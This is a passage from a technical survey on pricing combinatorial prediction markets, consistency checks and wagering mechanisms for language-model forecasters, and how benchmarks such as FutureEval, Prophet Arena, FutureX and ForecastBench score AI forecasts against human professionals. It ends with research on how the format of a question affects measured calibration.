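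Chen and colleagues proved the same for bets that an item will finish in a particular place, and for bets on pairs of yes-or-no events, such as a party winning both Ohio and Florida. But in a knockout tournament, a program can quickly price bets on whether a team will win a game in a given round. For bets on places, an auctioneer who only matches traders with each other can also calculate quickly, so the difficulty there comes from having to quote a price to everyone at any time.

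### What the remedies give up

An organiser could estimate the prices by random sampling instead, but Chen, Ghosh and colleagues warn in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) that traders may exploit errors in approximate prices and cause the organiser a large or even infinite loss. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that limit the loss even when prices aren't exact.

One method stores only the rank-probability matrix. When someone buys s shares of "A finishes first", the program multiplies the matching entry by e^(s/b), then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. Chen and colleagues adapted this from an algorithm for online learning, in which a program updates its weights after every new observation.

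The prices differ from those of the LMSR. In the example, Eva's 100 shares would raise "A finishes first" to about 0.485 instead of 0.576. The organiser's maximum loss rises from b · ln(n!) to b · n · ln n, or from $179 to $330 for three items. This limit holds only if the program splits every purchase into extremely small pieces. Otherwise, the possible loss grows with the amount of trading. Traders also can't bet on whether one item will beat another, because the matrix doesn't contain that information, as with Clara and Dan.

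An auction can avoid the subsidy altogether. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (Agrawal, Wang and Ye, 2008) describes one in which traders bet on any set of item-place pairs, such as "A second or B fourth", and receive $1 for each pair that comes true. The organiser collects all the orders and accepts the set with the best worst-case profit, so the money collected covers the payouts. A program can find the prices quickly. If a bet instead paid a flat $1 when any of its pairs came true, the organiser's problem would be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

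The drawback is that traders don't know whether the organiser has accepted their orders until the market closes. Agrawal and colleagues add that it is hard to work out the best bid or to ensure that traders bid honestly. They also describe how to turn the prices for places into probabilities for complete orders, by choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits those prices. The prices alone don't determine these probabilities, so the method relies on an assumption. For example, it would give every order a one-in-six chance for both Clara's and Dan's matrices, which neither of them believes.

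In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) design a market maker for only the bets the organiser wants to offer. They list conditions that a sensible market should meet. For example, splitting a purchase into parts shouldn't change its cost, buying a bet shouldn't lower its price, and no trade should guarantee a profit. They prove that such a market must have a convex cost function, and that its possible prices must be exactly the weighted averages of the bets' possible payoffs. For the three bets "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", the prices must therefore total between 1 and 2, as in the ranking section.

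The cost function then has the form

C(q) = the largest value of x · q − R(x) over all allowed price lists x

where R is a convex function, and the x that gives the largest value is the list of prices. With one bet per outcome and R equal to b times the log score's curve G from the first section, this is the LMSR. With many items, nobody has a short description of the allowed prices for pair bets, so Abernethy and colleagues use a larger set that is easy to describe. They give up the guarantee that no trade earns a sure profit, but since the larger set still contains every possible payoff, the organiser's loss stays limited.

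Constraint generation, a method by Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock, runs many small markets side by side and repairs contradictions between them. A program searches for prices that break a logical rule, such as a higher price for winning both Ohio and Florida than for winning Ohio. It then makes the trades an outside trader would make to profit from the contradiction, until the prices obey the rule. Chen, Ghosh and their co-authors report that the PredictWise election market used this approach. The method spreads information between related bets, but only through the rules the program checks. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) describes a more thorough search for contradictions. That search relies on software that usually works well but could in principle take an extremely long time.

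Numerical questions are much easier to price because their outcomes lie on a line. Dudík and colleagues use the example of the S&P 500's opening value in cents, which has 524,288 possible outcomes. Traders buy intervals, such as "between 2957.60 and 3804.59". The program stores these in a tree whose branches divide the line into smaller and smaller pieces, and each branch stores a partial sum for its piece. The number of steps needed to price an interval is proportional to the depth of the tree, which is at most a few dozen, and the prices are exactly those of the LMSR.

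The maximum loss still grows as the outcomes get finer. With b = 100, it is $1,317 for the S&P 500 market, and every halving of the smallest unit adds $69. Dudík and colleagues' other design runs several LMSR markets at different levels of detail, with smaller values of b at the finer levels, which keeps the total loss below a fixed limit at any precision. But large trades in narrow intervals then move prices more, and the program must keep removing contradictions between the levels.

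### Contradictory forecasts lose for certain

Arbitrage is a trade that makes a profit whatever happens. It is possible against any forecaster whose probabilities contradict each other, so it serves as a test of consistency. For example, the bot in the ranking section that gave three pairwise events an 80 percent chance each would lose at least 40 cents to someone who sold it $1 bets on all three at 80 cents each.

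*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's probabilities as the prices of a logarithmic market maker with b = $1. It measures how serious a contradiction is by the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 60 percent. A trader who moves the first price to about 45 percent and the second to about 55 percent makes about one cent whether or not the event happens. The paper counts a check as failed if this profit is at least one cent.

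The profit is a difference in log scores, so forecasts of 45 and 55 percent would have had a total log score 0.01 better than the model's, whatever the outcome. Like the log score, the measure is also stricter near 0 and 100 percent.

The study tested a range of language models on sets of logically related questions generated from forecasting websites and news articles, with each question asked separately. The table shows how often o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, failed each of ten checks, and how strongly the models' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to forecast worse.

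| Rule for events P, Q and R | o1-mini failures (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|
| P and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Rewording P changes nothing | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| "P and Q" lies within its logical limits | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
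| "P or Q" lies within its logical limits | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| The same rule for P, Q and R | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

Across all the checks, the correlation was 0.62 for website questions and 0.49 for news questions. Part of this reflects that better models do better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. The check on conditional probabilities had a much stronger correlation than MMLU, but it was the best of ten checks on a small group of models, so some of its lead may be due to chance. All the models date from 2024, and current ones may have different failure rates.

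Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the prices that the arbitrage trader would have set. The contradictions shrank on the checks used for the correction, but neither the other checks nor the Brier score reliably improved. This doesn't contradict the guaranteed gain, which applies to the total log score of all the related questions and not to the original question alone. In the example, moving the forecast from 50 to 45 percent worsens the score on the original question if the event happens. A bot can also be consistent without any information about the events, since always forecasting 50 percent passes the checks on opposites and rewording.

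### Markets and wagers among AI forecasters

Researchers have begun to use these mechanisms to combine the forecasts of several bots. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes markets in which language models trade in rounds. Before trading, a model can look up past trades and check how far a purchase would move the price. In some markets, the models can also post comments.

A market can combine only the information its traders have. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents, mainly based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, traded on yes-or-no questions through an LMSR with b = 100. Each began with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so accurate agents gained more influence. The agents were often all right or all wrong together, whereas with independent errors about four or five would have been wrong on a typical question. By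 the usual formula, N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to fewer than two. The agents also bet by a rough heuristic that didn't aim to move the price to their beliefs, so the LMSR's reward for honesty didn't directly apply.

In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster submits one forecast and one stake instead of making a sequence of trades, and the organiser averages the forecasts, weighted by stake. In an older version, a forecaster earns her stake times the difference between her score and the group's stake-weighted average score. Her best stake is then either zero or the maximum, which reveals little about how much better she expects to do than the group.

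Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payment to

stake × (own score − baseline from the others − c × stake)

where c is a constant set by the organiser. The baseline doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report, so a proper score still makes honesty the best policy, whatever the others do. If she expects to beat the baseline by A points, her best stake is A/(2c), and it is zero if she expects to do worse. A forecaster with twice the expected advantage therefore gets twice the weight.

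The choice of baseline involves a trade-off. Suppose two other forecasters have equal stakes and give an event 40 and 80 percent. If the baseline is their average Brier score, someone who reports 60 percent beats it by 0.04 whatever happens, so she can make a small, certain profit without knowing anything about the event. Using the score of their average forecast, which is also 60 percent, removes that profit, but she may then earn more when another forecaster's prediction improves, which can't happen with the average-score baseline. With either baseline, the organiser may have to add money, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the number of forecasters.

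Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, giving each a small added network that learned how much to stake. The combined predictions were about as good as those of methods that require central access to the models' internal data. Four of the five test sets contained exam-style or research questions, and the fifth, a forecasting set, was synthetic, so the experiments don't show how well the mechanism would forecast real events.

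### What profit measures that a score does not

In an LMSR, a trader profits by improving on the previous price, so her profit depends on when she trades. Suppose Eva and a friend both believe that A has a 57.6 percent chance of finishing first. Eva buys her 100 shares and expects a profit of $12.33. Her friend arrives after the price has reached 0.576 and expects no profit from trading, even though both forecasts would get the same log score.

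The largest prediction markets no longer have even this link between profit and the log score. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, where traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell. Kalshi also runs an order book. A subsidised market maker is worth its cost when traders are scarce but unnecessary in a busy market. Traders in an order book choose how much to buy at the posted prices, so their profit also depends on the size of their stake.

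Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example of a forecaster who is less accurate than the market but can still make money. The market price of an event is 50 cents, the forecaster believes the chance is 90 percent, and the true chance is 60 percent. She can expect to make 10 cents by buying one share at 50 cents. But if she moved the price to 90 percent in an LMSR with b = 100, she would buy about 220 shares at an average of 73 cents and could expect to lose $29.

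A forecaster can also beat the market on the Brier score and still lose money on average. In another example, a forecaster beats the market's score over three outcomes, then bets only on the one where she disagrees most with the price. She pays 10 cents for a share of an outcome that has a 5 percent chance.

Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster who beats the market under a proper score can expect a profit from a particular set of bets, if the market is liquid enough. Under the Brier score, her stake on each outcome is proportional to the difference between her probability and the price. Her expected profit is then

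score advantage over the market + divergence − liquidity loss

Divergence measures how far a trader's forecast is from the price, and liquidity loss is the extra she pays because her own purchases raise the price. In any market like the LMSR, the two cancel exactly, leaving only the score advantage. In a very liquid order book, the liquidity loss is close to zero, so disagreeing with the market adds to her profit.

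They applied these bets to 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 language models on Kalshi and Polymarket events, assuming the bets wouldn't move prices. The table gives three of the results under the Brier score, as percentages of the money staked.

| Model | Score advantage | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

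GPT-5.5 forecast worse than the market but still made a profit. Claude Fable 5 had a slightly larger score advantage than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a smaller return, although the margins of error overlap and the models didn't answer the same number of questions. When Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi, it had $360.67 after 26 days, an 80 percent return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 percent.

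Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, defend profit as a measure. They argue that buying a contract at 20 cents and being right shows more skill than agreeing with a price of 99 cents, because a trader profits only where the crowd is wrong. They gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and the models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for the last month of that period, the average loss was 1.1 percent. The models hadn't become better forecasters, but they chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi and could search for their own on Polymarket, and the two exchanges had different prices and rules. Another model made no trades on Kalshi, so its account there gives no information about its forecasts.

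*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays one agent's archived Polymarket forecasts and prices under five rules for choosing and sizing bets. The forecasts and prices are the same each time, so any difference in profit comes from the rules.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores agents without any trading. Agents submit probabilities for Polymarket questions, and their score is the Brier score of the market price at a common deadline minus their own Brier score, so an agent that copies the price gets zero. This keeps Zhang and colleagues' idea of rewarding only forecasts that improve on the crowd's, but removes the effects of stake size and trading order. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 still requires about 350 resolved predictions, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400.

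## How current benchmarks score AI forecasters beyond yes-or-no questions

Several live benchmarks test AI forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. Four of the main ones differ in what they ask for. Metaculus' *FutureEval* is a series of tournaments in which bots compete with each other and with professional forecasters. Prophet Arena, by Yang and colleagues, takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives language-model agents new questions every week. ForecastBench, the source of the examples about protests in Niger and the S&P 500, compares models with expert human forecasters.

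| Benchmark | Question formats | What the forecaster reports | Main score (direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | Yes-or-no, multiple choice, numerical | One probability, one per option, or a full distribution | Peer and head-to-head scores (higher is better) |
| Prophet Arena | Yes-or-no markets grouped into events | A probability for each market | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
| FutureX | Single choice, several answers, ranking, numerical | An answer without a probability | Weighted total over four levels (higher is better) |
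| ForecastBench | Yes-or-no | One probability | Brier Index from 0 to 100 percent (higher is better) |

### Peer and head-to-head scores

FutureEval has the widest range of probabilistic formats of the four. In its spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus reports that 56 percent of the questions were yes-or-no, 31 percent numerical and 13 percent multiple choice. One numerical question asked for the average American petrol price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 per gallon. Bots answer numerical questions with a whole probability distribution, and Metaculus knows of no other benchmark that evaluates distributions this precise.

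A log score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the question was, so Metaculus compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, her peer score is

100 × the average of ln(p / p′) over all the other forecasters

where p′ is the probability that the other forecaster gave to that outcome. Suppose three bots give an event chances of 80, 60 and 40 percent, and it happens. The first bot gets 100 × (ln(0.8/0.6) + ln(0.8/0.4))/2, or 49 points. The others get 6 and −55, and the three scores add up to zero.

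A bot can't change the other bots' forecasts, so its peer score is 100 times its own log score minus an amount it can't affect. Honest forecasts therefore still give the best expected score.

A peer score depends on how well the other forecasters do. If a fourth bot had given the event a 1 percent chance, the first three would have scored 179, 140 and 86 for the same forecasts. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring tournament, averaged 18.9 points, while the combined forecast of all users on Metaculus's main site averages 14.8. These averages don't show which is the better forecaster, because the two faced different opponents.

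Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores instead of the average, because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. One bot that answered 51 questions had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st.

A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two forecasters. If a team of bots gives the actual outcome 60 percent and a team of humans gives it 75 percent, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. A score of zero means the two did equally well.

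### How ten forecasts become one

Metaculus mainly compares a team of bots with a team of humans. The human team consists of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus chooses for their track records. In spring 2026 they answered 99 of the 297 questions. They had three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see any of this. The bot team consists of the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the bots by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favoured those that had been lucky on those questions.

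Metaculus combines the ten forecasts differently for each question type. For yes-or-no questions it takes the median probability. For multiple-choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three forecasters give options A, B and C probabilities of 60/30/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70 percent. The medians are 20, 30 and 10 percent, which become about 33, 50 and 17 percent after rescaling.

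For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the bots' distributions. If two bots submit bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centered at 0 and the other at 4, the average has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

Averaging forecasts is safer than taking their median. Because the logarithm is concave, the log score of an average distribution is never worse than the average of the members' log scores, whereas the median's score can be. If three bots give an event a 95 percent chance and seven give it 10 percent, the median is 10 percent. If the event happens, the team's log score is −2.30, while its members average −1.63. Part of any difference between numerical and yes-or-no results may therefore come from how Metaculus combines the forecasts, although it uses the same method for both teams.

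In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Teams of more than ten did worse because they included weaker bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the same pattern that summer, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Bots against professionals

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros in two seasons, with the number of questions in brackets. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from Metaculus' analysis of that quarter's tournament.

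| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numerical | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |
| All questions | −20.03 (93) | −1.25 (99) |

The spring total includes six numerical questions that the breakdown by question type leaves out. Judging by the other figures, the bots scored about +1 on average on those six.

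A multiple-choice score of −32.9 means that the bot team's probability for the right answer was typically about 72 percent of the Pros' probability. By spring 2026 that percentage had risen to 95. On yes-or-no questions it rose from 86 to 98 percent.

The bots' overall improvement is well supported. The 95 percent confidence interval was −28.63 to −11.41 in 2025 and −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026, so the two don't overlap. The change in the mix of questions explains little of the improvement. If the bots had kept their 2025 scores for each question type but faced the spring mix, they would have scored about −19.

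The differences between question types are much less certain. The spring confidence interval implies that the head-to-head score had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If the spread was similar for every type, the 95 percent intervals are roughly −7 to 2 for yes-or-no questions, −19 to 9 for multiple choice and −5 to 12 for numerical questions. All three contain zero and overlap heavily. Metaculus gives no interval for the numerical questions, because there were few of them and a test rejected the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. It advises readers not to give the breakdown by question type much credence.

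By the same rough calculation, the improvement since 2025 is two to three times its standard error for each question type. This is fair evidence that the bots improved on all three types, but there is hardly any evidence that they are now better at numerical questions than at the others.

Some of the numerical improvement may have come from better handling of the format. In 2025 the prompt for Metaculus's own bots did not mention the upper and lower limits of the question's range, and three of those bots were on the team. Metaculus later improved the prompt, and none of its bots were on the spring team. Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst forecasts. Human forecasters can't enter such forecasts on the website either.

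Some bot makers also put narrow spikes of probability on round numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Humans, who draw their forecasts on a screen, can't easily do this. Metaculus changes the scoring of such questions when it notices, but any question it misses inflates the bots' numerical score.

The head-to-head scores also aren't on a common scale across question types. A forecaster who is certain and right beats one who spreads probability evenly by 69 points on a yes-or-no question and by 139 points on a question with four options. On a continuous question, the gap has no upper limit in principle. A 3-point lead on numerical questions therefore doesn't meaningfully offset a 3-point deficit on yes-or-no questions, and the overall average depends on how many questions of each type the organisers include.

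FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has its own benchmark of 2,386 past questions. It scores 2,015 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and 371 numerical questions with the ranked probability score (RPS), then pools the results. Its own agent leads with a pooled score of 0.116. The Brier score and an RPS averaged over thresholds both lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the questions equally hard. Doubling the number of thresholds can halve the averaged RPS if the new ones are so far out that every forecaster is certain about them.

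In spring 2026 the Pros scored better than the bots on 64 percent of the questions. If both teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1 percent of the time. But the bots often won by larger margins, so the average margin was close to zero. The average is the better measure, because a forecaster can win most questions by exaggerating and lose heavily on the rest, like the forecaster in the first section who reported 99 percent instead of 80.

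Wilson reports a gap of −0.26 in summer 2026, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). The implied margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the result is consistent with a modest advantage for either side. The change since spring was not significant either. The teams are now too close for a single season to separate them. At the spread seen in spring, a test would need about 1,700 shared questions, or about seventeen seasons' worth, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

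When Metaculus ranked individual people and bots together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Some of the bots' strength as a team therefore comes from combining forecasts whose errors partly cancel.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena tests how well models use the information they are given. Yang and colleagues give every model the same current market prices and the same news reports, collected by one search agent. Each model then gives a probability for every market in an event. Models forecast several times before an event resolves, but the researchers drop forecasts from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

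The researchers report three measures for each model. The first is the Brier score, averaged over each event's markets. The second is calibration error, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gaps between those probabilities and how often the events happened. The third is the return from betting a dollar on each market according to the model's forecasts. The table covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

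| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Money back per dollar (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

GPT-5's Brier score could not be distinguished from the market's, since both had a margin of error of 0.006. The three models were better calibrated than the market, but all of them lost money. Claude Sonnet 4 had a worse Brier score than Grok 4 but a better return. Several models beat the market when they forecast well in advance, but the market did better near the end because it reacted faster to news. All these models are more than a year old.

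The benchmark includes many events with several outcomes, but its headline score probably reflects them only weakly. Events with many markets, like the thirty-team championship, produce very low average Brier scores, so a data set dominated by them would score much lower than 0.19. Most events must therefore have few markets or unusually uncertain ones. Sport supplies 76 percent of the events, and a match between two teams amounts to a yes-or-no question.

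*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayed events for testing and training forecasting agents, instead uses the multi-outcome Brier score to score all of an event's options together, so an event with many options affects a model's average far more than it does on Prophet Arena. Before scoring, a program sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. It also requires exact option names, so a model that misspells one can lose the probability it assigned to that option.

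Papers that report Prophet Arena scores may have used different events. *ForeDreamer* (2026) tested a forecasting agent with a memory on a snapshot of 1,200 questions in eight categories, so its Brier scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### FutureX

FutureX covers a wide range of formats, including rankings and numbers. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), agents submit their answers on Wednesdays, and the questions fall into four levels:

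| Level | Questions | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single choice from a few options | 10% |
| 2 | Several correct answers, which need a wide search | 20% |
| 3 | Open-ended, about things that change little | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about things that change a lot | 40% |

Despite these formats, Yang and colleagues class FutureX as one of the benchmarks that ask for an outcome and check its accuracy. It does not test probabilistic forecasting, so an agent that is 95 percent sure of its answer gets the same score as one that is 30 percent sure of the same answer.

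This matters most at the fourth level. Two agents might both predict that a volatile share will close at $50, though one thinks it will almost certainly close between $49 and $51 and the other between $30 and $70. Someone deciding whether to buy the share would want to know which agent is right about the risk, but their predictions don't show it. For rankings and numbers, the agent's best answer also depends on the scoring formula, as with any single best guess.

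The weights have a large effect on the final order. An agent that scores 80, 60, 30 and 10 on the four levels gets 33 overall, and one that scores 60, 50, 35 and 20 gets 34.5. The second agent ranks higher because open-ended questions carry 70 percent of the weight. Luck as well as skill can raise scores on unpredictable questions, so a lead at the fourth level means little unless it is based on many questions. The scores also cover only the resolved questions in each week's set, and the questions and their difficulty change weekly.

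### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench's human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The benchmark uses "dataset questions", generated from public datasets, and "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

The research group Epoch AI describes the main score as a Brier Index adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster gets 100 percent, an uninformed guess gets 50 percent, and a forecaster who is always certain and wrong gets zero. One minus the square root of the Brier score gives the same values in these three cases. The index is easier to read than a raw Brier score, but it only measures yes-or-no forecasts.

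In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions, it was the first system from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

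The evidence for parity is that the institute couldn't show a difference. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41 percent of the time for Cassi AI's system and 14 to 16 percent of the time for the others. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small gap in either direction. The institute says they fit parity better than they fit a lead for the AI systems.

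Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters last answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would do on today's questions, and acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and that teams did consistently better than individuals in a randomised trial. It also suspects that the AI systems partly copy market prices.

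The institute treats success on market questions as significant because they often need judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment also objects that some of the institute's examples, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

The company has a commercial interest in concluding that human superforecasters are still better, but its criticism of the baseline is sound, and the institute listed the age of the forecasts first among its own caveats. The company's evidence for the superforecasters is weaker. It consists of its own client work, which it calls a small sample, and forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave an interest rate cut a 100 percent chance, while the market probability was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. But after a single cut, the Brier scores of forecasts of 100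 and 92 percent differ by only 0.0064, so it would take a long series of decisions to show that such confidence was justified.

Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros had led the bots "by a large margin" in every competition, but in the later FutureEval results they led by only 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. Those tournaments avoid the problems that Good Judgment identifies in ForecastBench, since the Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and discuss them as a team. The small leads therefore make it less likely that an outdated baseline alone explains the ForecastBench result. However, the Pros are not the same people as the superforecasters, and the bot team combines ten systems chosen for their results. FutureEval's questions also resolve within a few months, so the tournaments provide little evidence about long-range forecasts.

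ForecastBench's parity result applies only to yes-or-no questions. The institute announced in July that it planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecaster predictions. Quantile questions would show whether parity extends to numerical forecasts, but scoring them would again raise the problem of averaging losses in different units.

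## How the way a forecast is requested changes measured calibration

Comparing a model's yes-or-no forecasts with its numerical ones makes sense only if both formats measure the same skill. In people they don't, since the same person can look fairly well calibrated when judging probabilities and very overconfident when stating ranges. Language models' results also differ between formats, and some of the differences come from how the answers are processed and scored.

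### Why people state ranges that are too narrow

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found that people were far more overconfident when they produced ranges than when they judged the probability of a statement, such as that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants. In studies of this kind, when people say they are 100 percent certain that a range contains the true value, it often does so only about 40 percent of the time. A consistent forecaster would express the same belief either way. For example, a banker who gives a range as 90 percent likely to contain next year's interest rate would, if shown that range, say the rate has a 90 percent chance of falling inside it.

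That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the statements concerned one threshold and a range has two ends. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) used the same ranges for both tasks. Twenty students produced 50, 75 and 100 percent ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, forty at each level. Another twenty judged how likely each range was to be right. The judges' probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average, and the producers were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). When the judges then produced their own ranges, they did about as badly as the first group. In two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated ranges instead of producing them.

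Hansson and colleagues explain the gap without assuming any bias in how people think. They argue that a small sample gives a good estimate of a proportion but a poor estimate of the extremes. Suppose a student doesn't know Burma's population, recalls three other Asian countries and uses the smallest and largest as her 100 percent range. Burma is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fourth in population among the four countries, so it lies outside her range half the time. A student who judges a stated range can instead recall three countries and count how many fall inside it. Her answer will be imprecise, but on average it will be about right.

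Ranges based on a recalled sample miss more true values than the sample's narrow spread alone would predict, because the sample may also be centred in the wrong place. In the simulation with four recalled values, 50 percent ranges contained 34 percent of true values, compared with 39 percent if they had been centred correctly. The theory also predicts almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they showed some. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the judges and producers recalled some of the same countries, so the judges tended to confirm the producers' mistakes.

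Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, consider a different cause of low coverage, which is random variation in the width of people's ranges. This variation lowers coverage because making a range too narrow reduces its chance of containing the answer by more than making it too wide by the same amount increases it. If errors follow a bell curve and a forecaster makes half of her 80 percent ranges 50 percent too narrow and the other half 50 percent too wide, her ranges will contain the answer only 71 percent of the time. But Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should have been. On a bell curve, 80 percent ranges that narrow would contain the answer 39 percent of the time.

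These explanations are compatible, since small samples from memory would produce ranges that are both too narrow and erratic in width. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts that Soll and Klayman also found people were more overconfident when they gave one 80 percent range than when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each with 90 percent confidence, although the two requests are mathematically the same. Asking for each bound separately may make people search their memory twice.

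### Splitting an option raises its probability

Fox and Clemen (2005) showed that people give an event more total probability when a multiple-choice question splits it into several options, an effect known as partition dependence. They attribute it to a bias towards giving every option equal probability.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that inflation will be below 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will be 2 percent or more. The probabilities she reports are a weighted average of her belief (70 percent) and an equal split across the options (30 percent). With these two options, she gives "2 percent or more" a probability of 64 percent. If the organiser divides that option into "2 to 3", "3 to 4" and "above 4", she gives the three a combined 71.5 percent, although her belief hasn't changed. A check for consistency within either question wouldn't detect the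 problem, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

Partition dependence matters for numerical forecasts because one remedy for overly narrow ranges is to divide all possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each. Haran reports in a doctoral dissertation that this method reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. Some of the improvement may come from partition dependence, since forecasters give some probability to bins far from their best guess merely because those bins are listed. If so, an organiser could make the same people look underconfident by adding more bins at the extremes.

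Li and colleagues found in a text-classification test that language models also answer differently when options appear together. They didn't split options into parts, so the test doesn't show partition dependence.

### Ranges from language models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90 percent intervals on 1,000 numerical questions. The questions were generated from news articles and had resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search a fixed archive of about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. All the models had documented training cutoffs before September 2025, so the results don't cover the most recent models.

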